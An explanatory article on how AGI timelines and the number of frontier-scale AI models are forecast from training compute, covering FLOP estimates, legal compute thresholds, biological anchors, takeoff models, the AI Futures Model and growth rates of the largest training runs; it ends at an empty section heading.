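# AGI timelines, compute forecasts and the number of frontier-scale AI models

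## What "frontier-scale" and "common" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Nobody can measure how far off it is, so forecasters most often base their forecasts on computing power, which is measurable and seems to drive progress. Over the past decade, models trained with more computation have mostly been more capable, and computing power depends on chip output and electricity supply, which people can project with some confidence. The same projections can help estimate how many very large AI models will exist in a given year. That number matters because a world with three such models, each inside a rich company, would differ from one with three hundred.

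People often confuse the two forecasts, which share most of their inputs. Much of the confusion comes from vocabulary, starting with "AGI" itself. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has also said more than once that AGI has arrived. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* fairly objects that nobody can settle the matter while the term has no agreed meaning.

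Forecasters usually define AGI, but their definitions differ. In a 2023 survey, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers two versions of nearly the same question. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance by 2116 of machines that could take over every occupation. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. This is an extreme case, but definitions routinely move AGI dates by several years, so two forecasters with different dates may disagree only about what "AGI" means.

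### Training compute

Training a language model means adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* explains a FLOP as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the computer's version of decimal notation. "FLOPS" with a capital S usually means operations per second, a measure of a chip's speed.

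There are two standard ways to estimate training compute. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding up the steps. Passing one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which is roughly Meta's Llama 3.1-405B:

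6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Most work on this subject relies on databases from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, which lists that model at 3.8 × 10^25. Text used twice in training counts twice. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only some of their parts, so only the active parameters go into the formula. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, takes about as much compute per token to train as a plain 50-billion-parameter model.

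If the developer has not published those figures, one can count hardware instead:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips actually reach. They spend a lot of time waiting for memory or for each other, and Epoch AI puts the typical figure for large training runs at 30–50%. For an example, take OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An A100 peaks at about 3 × 10^14 operations per second. With utilisation of one third and 8 million seconds (about 93 days):

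25,000 × (3 × 10^14) × 1/3 × (8 × 10^6) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25. The match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because Epoch AI also relied on secondhand reports of the hardware and the duration. Utilisation is uncertain too. In an analysis of developers' spending, Epoch AI assumed only 15–35% for ordinary training and 5–20% for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces answers and is rewarded for good ones. For models whose developers disclose almost nothing, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

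By convention, training compute covers only the final run, not experiments or abandoned attempts. This exclusion matters more than it used to. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, but that OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 when experiments are included. A developer's largest run can therefore shrink in a year when its total compute use grows.

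### Frontier-scale in 2023, ordinary in 2026

People call a model "frontier-scale" if its training compute exceeds either a fixed threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, or a moving threshold set relative to the largest training run so far. A model that passes a fixed threshold stays above it, so the total number of such models can never fall. Epoch AI's main forecast of model numbers, *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts a model as near the largest run if it used more than 10% of that run's compute.

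Epoch AI's database page, *Data on AI Models*, uses "frontier" only for models in the top ten by training compute on the day of release, while its study of how long training runs last used the top five. Such rankings are useful for tracking trends but can't help predict how many frontier models there will be, because a top ten always has ten members. In policy writing, the word often has little to do with compute. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), by Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way, applies it to whatever is state of the art. In May 2026 he counted seven such models, each from a different company.

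A model can stay above a fixed threshold but fall below a moving one, as GPT-4 did. When OpenAI released it in March 2023, it was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so it was frontier-scale on any definition. In February 2025 xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4 had taken less than 5% of that, so it was no longer within a factor of ten of the largest training run. GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 FLOP, according to figures in Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) attributes those figures to Epoch AI's estimates.

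A new model trained with exactly GPT-4's compute in late 2026 would still exceed the 10^25 threshold, but it would use about a fiftieth of the compute of the largest run, and its scale would be unremarkable. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that, by December 2025, a single site could complete more than twenty such runs a month.

Models above 10^23 FLOP are an earlier, smaller-scale example of frontier-scale models becoming common. The first were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing programs that DeepMind published in 2017. Epoch AI notes that they used more than ten times as much compute as any earlier model. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above that threshold.

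The number of models above a fixed compute threshold grows almost automatically as long as developers keep training big models, but the number near the largest run does not. In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, more than 200 models have passed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 released that year are within a factor of ten of the largest. Frontier-scale models would therefore be common by 2030 only if "frontier-scale" is defined by the fixed threshold.

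### A hundred of what?

"Common" has no agreed number attached. A hundred publicly known models is a reasonable mark, since by then no small group of people could keep track of them all. The trickier part is deciding what to count, because at least five different things could become common, and they do so at very different speeds:

- Base models, each the product of one large initial training run.
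- Released versions of those base models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training its earlier V3 further, so there are two products and one base model. Outsiders can add versions of their own whenever a developer lets people download the weights (the trained parameters).
- Developers able to train at that scale. There are always fewer of these than models. The 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI had identified by mid-2025 came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.
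- Models with a given capability, whatever compute they took.
- Running copies of one model, whose number depends on the chips available to run it and not on how many training runs there have been.

Capability is the measure people most often confuse with scale. Training methods improve, so the same capability needs less compute every year. Epoch AI cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. After three years, matching GPT-4 would take about a sixth of the original compute (3.6 × 10^24 FLOP) at the slow end and about 1/150 (1.4 × 10^23 FLOP) at the fast end. Both are below 10^25 FLOP, so models as good as GPT-4 can become common without any increase in the number of models above GPT-4's scale.

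Epoch AI's forecast counts distinct training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which share a base model, count as one. It covers only "notable" models, which Epoch AI's database defines as those that advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had over a million monthly users, cost more than a million dollars or mattered historically. This excludes almost nothing at the top of the range, since a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is notable for that alone. But it excludes many smaller models, and Epoch AI considered only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP notable. Any forecast for a fixed threshold will therefore become an undercount as the largest training runs move far above it. The forecast also omits models of any size that companies keep to themselves.

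Even the line between a base model and a version is hard to draw. Epoch AI's list leaves out variants and finetunes, but it has separate entries for GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. Epoch AI notes that o1 and o3 are each probably built on a base model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If o1 is GPT-4o with additional training, the list counts one training run twice.

### Where the fixed thresholds come from

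Most of the round numbers in these forecasts are legal thresholds. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Regulators can also designate models below that threshold case by case and, as Sexton points out, can adjust the threshold.

The figure of 10^26 appeared in the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the outgoing Biden administration issued in January 2025. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models above that threshold. In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to start, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

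California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both still define a frontier model by 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, and neither has the EU's explicit option of designating a model on other grounds, according to Sexton. In California, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 report by the trade publication The Paypers, gives the same revenue threshold for New York, where the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois signed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers.

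Legislators care how many models a threshold will cover because each one creates work, and an office staffed to read five safety reports a year cannot properly read two hundred. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who keep a fixed threshold will need far more capacity unless they raise it over time. Sexton prefers definitions that officials can update, ideally with reference to what models can do. Simply raising the threshold has a drawback, because better training methods may let a model below the new threshold do what only models well above the old one could do when the law passed.

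The forecasts don't account for the revenue test. Where the heavier duties depend on a developer's revenue, the number of companies that must publish frameworks could stay below ten even if hundreds of models exceed 10^26 FLOP. A state planning its budget would want a forecast of the number of developers, which Epoch AI leaves to future work.

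## How an AGI forecast is tied to an amount of compute

A compute-based AGI forecast depends on a threshold, the amount of compute that would be enough to train an AGI. Unlike a legal threshold, this amount is unknown, so forecasters spread their probability over a wide range of amounts. They then project how much compute developers will be able to afford each year and check how much of the range it exceeds. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* reduces the method to estimating how much compute the training takes and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

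### The calculation

The forecasts use effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. If a new method cuts the compute a model needs to a third, each FLOP counts as three. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has a typical projection, which multiplies investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress:

E(t) = dollars spent on the largest run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

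Here t is the year, and algorithmic efficiency equals 1 in whatever year the forecaster picks as a baseline. Call the effective compute that AGI requires R. Then:

chance that AGI is affordable by year t = P(R ≤ E(t))

If E grows by the same factor g every year, the wait for any particular R is:

years to wait = log10(R ÷ E today) ÷ log10(g)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose today's largest run uses 10^27 effective FLOP, and a forecaster splits the probability as follows.

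| Effective compute AGI needs | Forecaster's chance | Years to wait if E grows 10× a year | Years to wait if E grows 2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^29 FLOP | 20% | 2 | 6.6 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 30% | 3 | 10.0 |
| 10^31 FLOP | 30% | 4 | 13.3 |
| 10^32 FLOP | 10% | 5 | 16.6 |
| Out of reach at any price | 10% | never | never |

The chance of AGI reaches 50% after three years if compute grows fast and after ten if it grows slowly. If AGI requires ten times as much compute, that date comes one year later with fast growth and 3.3 years later with slow growth. With fast growth, even a hundredfold error in the estimated requirement shifts the date by only two years.

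Actual growth has lately been close to the fast case. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates it at about twelvefold a year, with training compute growing fourfold and better methods making that compute go three times as far. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about eleven months. But 80,000 Hours also expects that investment and research can't keep growing this fast much beyond 2030, so a realistic forecast has to switch from fast to slow growth partway through. In the example, if growth drops from tenfold to twofold a year after four years, reaching the 10^32 requirement takes 7.3 years instead of five, and higher requirements take much longer. This is why many compute-based forecasts put a lot of probability on the next few years and spread the rest over decades.

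The formula gives the date when the training run becomes affordable, meaning that somebody could pay for it. They would still have to decide to do the run and then carry it out.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast of this kind dates from 2020, and its numbers are now outdated. The idea behind it is older. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) begins its survey of past methods with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted AGI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

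Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what it would take to train such a system, which is a much bigger number than what it takes to run one. Her target was "transformative AI", with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the training compute for a brain-like neural network, using 2020 methods, as:

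training FLOP = FLOP per second of thought × seconds per horizon × number of horizons

A horizon is roughly how long the model has to act before it finds out whether it did well. Cotra guessed that the model would use about 10^16 FLOP per second of thought, ten times her central estimate for the human brain, and have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of training examples, each one horizon long, grows with the number of parameters.

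The horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. She found everything from one second to several years plausible, and a year is about 3 × 10^7 seconds. The compute requirement rises in proportion to the horizon length, so this unknown accounts for most of the spread in her median estimates, which ran from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

She combined these networks with some stranger anchors and weighted them by judgement:

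| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network with feedback in seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like computation, but about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with feedback in hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network with feedback in months or years | 15% |
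| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | 10% |

Cotra also ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaStar, and lowered the probability of amounts up to 10^27 FLOP. She argued that if so little compute were enough, some company would already have built AGI.

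The largest runs have now reached that cut-off. In Cotra's units, GPT-6 Astra's run counts as far more than its raw FLOP, because methods have improved since 2020. Six years of improvement, across the range of rates Epoch AI cites, would put it between about 3 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^31 FLOP, and the upper figure is above her lowest neural-network median. The run's position on her scale is therefore uncertain by a factor of several hundred, even before adding the uncertainty about AGI itself.

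The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Biological Anchors* gives the resulting forecast as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the forecast earlier, to 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI progress had surprised her, and she had come to think that short-horizon training might achieve a lot. She had also lowered her threshold for transformative AI, because an AI that automated most AI research might transform the world before it could do every remote worker's job.

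Cotra's 2020 forecast now looks about twenty years too late, mostly because it underestimated growth in effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the forecast's expected growth of 3.6-fold a year with the 10.7-fold growth in Epoch AI's data. Cotra was close on spending and chip prices but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the real figure was nearer 200%. Her main evidence was one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match an old model halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She had warned readers that she spent less time on this input than on any other.

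The waiting-time formula shows how much that matters. The retrospective puts the gap between 2020 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take almost 22 years to close at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Cotra's median was later still, because spending in her projection grows more slowly once a single run costs around $200 billion.

Assuming slower growth than Cotra did moves the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's compute requirement but used the growth rates that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted for chip prices, spending and algorithms. This moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Growth turned out to be much faster than even Cotra expected.

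Her choice of anchors has affected the forecast less than critics feared. According to Astral Codex Ten, a forecaster who drops all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gets nearly the same date, because the extreme anchors cancel out, whether by design or by luck. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky conceded most of the specific criticisms but still found the method useful for putting rough limits on the date. Even for that purpose, it did poorly at the near end, giving less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast.

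### Davidson's takeoff model

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, adopted Cotra's compute requirement and added the effect of AI on the research and the economy that produce it, which she had left out. He used a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 methods for an AI that could do practically all cognitive tasks. His best guess was 10^32 FLOP for an AI that could readily do 20% of those tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020.

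The gap of four orders of magnitude between the two is a guess, and Davidson thought anything from one to eight plausible. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that crossing the gap might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes gives an estimate of about two. A 10% bigger brain seems to go with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times bigger might, "extrapolating heroically", be enough to cross the gap.

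Davidson expected the world to "wake up" to AI's value once AI could readily automate about 6% of tasks. After that, he assumed worldwide spending on AI chips would double every three years or so, and the share of those chips used for the largest training run would triple every year until it hit a cap. He also assumed FLOP per dollar would double about every three years at first, and algorithmic efficiency every 2.2 years. Together, these trends raise the largest run's effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until the share reaches its cap, and by 0.4 a year after that.

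Four orders of magnitude take eight years at an average of 0.5 a year. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution reduced that to five. When Davidson drew the uncertain inputs at random over many runs, the median was three years. The median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he got from Cotra's framework with the same requirement.

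That date has also been superseded. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth figures and, according to Astral Codex Ten, got 2030. The same distribution for the compute requirement has therefore produced medians from 2030 to about 2090. Some of that spread comes from Davidson's additions, but most comes from different assumptions about growth. People can check those assumptions every year, unlike estimates of how much compute AGI needs.

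### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its current model in December 2025. The model bases the compute requirement on the measured performance of existing AIs rather than on the human brain. Its first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone falls well short of AGI, but its arrival is easier to predict, and the model simulates how fast AI would improve afterwards.

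The original version relied on time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. The procedure went like this:

1. Fit the growth of time horizons against effective compute.
2. Guess what time horizon an automated coder would have.
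3. Read off the effective compute at which the trend gets there.
4. Project effective compute forward, allowing for slower growth in chips and staff and for AI's help with research.
5. Repeat many times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

The time horizon an automated coder would need is hard to guess, and could be anywhere from a month to more than a hundred years. The shape of the trend is arguably a bigger problem. On a pure exponential, each doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of progress. The forecasters think doublings should get easier, since an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. Switching to a pure exponential moved the automated coder forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, from about 2029 to 2034.

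According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the single parameter that governs the shape of the trend can shift the forecast date from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has eight parameters instead of 33 and predicts near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032. A forecast shouldn't shift by 21 years because of a parameter that nobody can measure, though a simpler model isn't automatically a better one.

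With Eli Lifland's inputs, the December 2025 version of the model had a median arrival date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

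log2(19) = 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model uses the same trend less directly. It uses the current uplift and its growth rate to calculate how quickly coding tasks become automatable as effective compute rises, then calculates the effective compute at which AI can do them all.

Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thinks that is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026, the average answer was 4. The simple calculation gives spring 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 if it starts from 4. Lengthening the doubling time from five months to ten gives early 2030. These big disagreements about the present move the date by less than three years, so uplift is a much steadier basis for a forecast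 than time horizons. That depends on uplift continuing to grow exponentially, and the figures for its growth come mostly from employees' impressions of their own productivity.

The other new method uses the leading AI developer's revenue. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index has lately been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder, then use the revenue trend to find the corresponding capability level.

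Their August median dates for an automated coder, after personal adjustments, were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They differed far more on the date by which an automated coder was 90% likely, which was April 2030 for Kokotajlo and October 2070 for Lifland. The project published newer dates in November. All of these dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

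Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is some reassurance, but less than if three separate teams had used them, because he chose the inputs each time and all three methods feed into the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters also admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

They have also started to doubt effective compute, the central quantity in their forecasting model. It is only meaningful relative to some measure of capability, because "three times more efficient" means reaching the same capability with a third of the compute. Developers now also spend heavily on reinforcement learning and on letting models think for longer, so a single number for training compute explains less of a model's capability than it did. The project's website now shows the capabilities index by default,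 but the forecasting model is still based on effective compute.

### Is AGI waiting for compute?

The reasoning so far assumes that some affordable amount of compute would be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, thought this was Cotra's basic mistake. He expected some new approach to make her calculation irrelevant, and didn't think such a discovery could be treated as ordinary algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares this to aircraft, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900, when more money for engines would not have made up for the missing design.

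Several things might be missing now. Kokotajlo takes two seriously, the ability to keep learning on the job and the ability to learn from as little data as people do. In December 2025 he said he wouldn't be surprised if progress so far had covered only a small part of the distance. Halstead suspects that poor judgement or a lack of trustworthiness could hold AIs back even when they have enough technical skill. Davidson's model leaves out data and training environments. 80,000 Hours is fairly bullish but allows that AI might never get good at long, ill-defined work whose results are hard to check.

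The best reply is that the forecast only needs compute to be the scarcest ingredient. A company that can spend billions of dollars on one training run can also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments, and it has a strong incentive to find whatever else is missing. The record since 2020 supports this. Models have kept improving roughly in line with effective compute, and no new paradigm has replaced the one Cotra was extrapolating. The biggest surprise, the jump in time horizons around 2024, came when developers trained existing language models to reason at length.

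This is good evidence that compute was the bottleneck for the last six years, but weaker evidence that it will remain the bottleneck until AGI. That is partly because the framework counts any discovery that lets developers do more with the same chips as algorithmic progress afterwards, whether or not anyone could have forecast it. Reasoning models, for example, fit the trend in hindsight, but a curve of effective compute would not have led anyone to invent them.

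The objection can also lead to earlier dates. Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought people would find a new approach long before the 2050s if the existing one needed that long. A sceptic who thinks something essential is missing can still use the formula by putting more weight on "out of reach at any price". Cotra gave that possibility 10%, said 25% would be defensible, and assumed that it meant no transformative AI this century. In the invented example above, raising it from 10% to 40% and scaling down the other probabilities delays the median by just one year with fast growth, from three years to four, so a comparison of median dates alone would barely show the change.

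### When AI speeds up its own research

If AI does more and more of the work of improving AI, forecasters can no longer extrapolate algorithmic efficiency as a steady trend. In Davidson's account, if AI can do half of the tasks in an area of research, people can concentrate on the other half and get through it twice as fast. In general, if AI does a fraction x of the tasks, output rises by at least a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − x). Davidson estimated that, with plenty of AIs running, automating half the tasks could increase output as much as eightfold. In his simulations, automation cut the time AI took to go from doing 20% of tasks to 100% by a factor of about 2.5.

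The 80,000 Hours growth rates show what this does to the link between compute and dates. Fourfold growth in training compute is 0.60 orders of magnitude a year, and threefold growth in efficiency is 0.48. Suppose AGI is four orders of magnitude away, another invented number:

| | Years to cover four orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Both grow at their current rates | 3.7 |
| AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 2.6 |
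| Training compute stops growing, no help from AI | 8.4 |
| Training compute stops growing, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress | 4.2 |

In the last case, AGI arrives only half a year later than on current trends, even though the largest training run hasn't grown. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates this possibility by holding compute constant after AI has automated AI research and letting only software improve.

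The table somewhat overstates software's contribution, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. If compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would probably slow down too. The AI Futures Project therefore tracks the compute available for experiments, as well as "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so research that goes twice as fast doesn't keep efficiency growing twice as fast forever. The group's April 2025 model left this out. The group later corrected this and also lowered its estimate of how much AI would help before coding is fully automated, and together these changes made the forecast date about two years later. In August 2026 the group added another delay, the time it takes to train a new model before a better method has any benefit.

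Even with these constraints, most of the progress towards AGI in most of the group's simulations comes from software. An AGI date is therefore a weaker guide to the physical compute used in the largest training run than it was in Cotra's framework. The first AGI could come from a run not much bigger than GPT-6 Astra's if methods improve quickly enough, or it might take a hundred times as much compute if they stall.

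### The first system, not the tenth

None of these forecasts includes a count of models or depends on a second company's budget. Cotra said explicitly in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that her date is when it becomes affordable to train one transformative model, which people then copy and put to work everywhere. Davidson tracked the largest training run, and the AI Futures Project defines its automated coder by what the leading company has.

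The same AGI date can therefore be consistent with very different numbers of large models. Suppose the first AGI comes from a run of 10^29 FLOP in 2030. The remaining training compute that year would be enough for one more run of the same size if the first run takes half of the total, or 99 more if it takes one percent. Davidson's assumptions point towards the case with little room for other runs. Under them, the largest run's share of the world's chips triples each year, so the number of runs of that size that the world could carry out at once falls by two thirds each year.

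A forecast of when the tenth AGI will be built would need the tenth-largest training budget instead of the largest, and a rough estimate of how quickly the leader's methods reach other developers. If the tenth developer used the same methods as the leader and its budget bought a tenth as much compute, its system would follow the first by about eleven months at today's growth in effective compute, which is twelvefold a year. If effective compute only doubled each year, the gap would be more than three years.

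## How fast the largest training run can grow

All of these dates depend on how fast the largest training run grows. The usual figure, four to five times a year, comes from a May 2024 study in which Epoch AI fitted trends to several parts of its database. It found that training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year among notable models since 2010, 4.2-fold among the ten largest models at the time since about 2018, and fivefold among the largest language models since 2020. Compute for the top ten had grown faster before 2018, perhaps because early researchers worked on small machines and could easily move to bigger ones.

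Epoch AI checked the figure by extrapolating from GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold annual growth predicts a largest run of 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and fivefold growth predicts 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, still gives fivefold growth a year for language models. That trend rests mostly on models from before mid-2025, because the leading developers have disclosed little since. The few later figures suggest slower growth. The largest known training run grew by a factor of about 2.2 in the 19 months between Grok-3 in February 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have produced a run nearly six times the size of Astra's by then. Two rough estimates aren't enough to overturn a trend fitted to dozens of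 models, and a company may have done a larger run without publishing its size. But anyone who projects fivefold annual growth from today's largest known run is assuming that growth will speed up again.

### Money, chips and time

The compute in a run is the product of four things:

training compute = dollars of hardware × FLOP per second per dollar × run length × utilisation

Their growth rates multiply too. Utilisation has risen by perhaps 10% a year, on thin data, so the table leaves it out.

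| Ingredient | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Purchase price of the hardware used | 2.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.35× |
| Run length | 1.4× |
| All three together | 4.7× |

The product falls within the measured range, but partly by luck, because the three rates cover different years and models. The growth can also be broken down by counting chips instead of dollars. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the speed of each chip 1.41-fold and run length 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth came from using more chips, a third from longer runs and the rest from faster chips.

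The spending figure comes from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, who priced the hardware behind the largest models up to the end of 2023. They distinguish the purchase price from the amortised cost, which is the value the chips lose during the run plus the electricity. For GPT-4 the two were $800 million and $40 million. The gap is so wide because the chips remain useful afterwards. In their model a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, so if GPT-4's chips were two years old when training began, they had kept 52% of their price, and a run of 93 days used up about 8% of that:

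$800 million × 0.52 × 0.08 ≈ $33 million

Electricity and rounding make up most of the rest. The purchase price matters more for working out who can do such a run, since somebody has to spend $800 million on the chips even if the developer rents them for only three months.

Amortised training cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would take the largest run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's dashboard now shows training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold annual growth in chip performance per dollar gives compute growth of 5.2-fold a year, with no separate adjustment for the length of runs because their cost already reflects it.

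The 1.49 is a newer estimate of chip progress than the 1.35 in the table. Epoch AI calculated it from the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecast that uses the average can therefore be quite inaccurate for any particular year.

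### Why runs can't keep getting longer

Longer runs have been a cheap way to grow, since a company that trains for six months instead of three gets twice the compute from the same chips. The catch is that an early start locks in old technology. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a fixed date, and better chips and methods together multiply what a month of training achieves by G every year. A run of L years then achieves something proportional to

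L × G^(−L)

which is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln(G). Epoch AI assumes that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so G is 4.05:

1 ÷ ln(4.05) = 0.715 years ≈ 8.6 months

If a training run would take longer than about nine months, the developer would do better to wait and start later. On the current trend, runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit is soft because developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips partway through a run, and because nobody knows the pace of algorithmic progress precisely. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the best length would be under six months. An AI that sped up AI research would therefore give developers a reason to shorten their runs, and the largest run could shrink just as capabilities were improving fastest.

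If training runs stop getting longer, the 4.7-fold growth in the table drops to about 3.4-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either in bigger data centres or by spreading a run across several. The yearly growth factor for the number of chips in a run would then have to be about 40% higher.

### Chip supply and the labs' share of it

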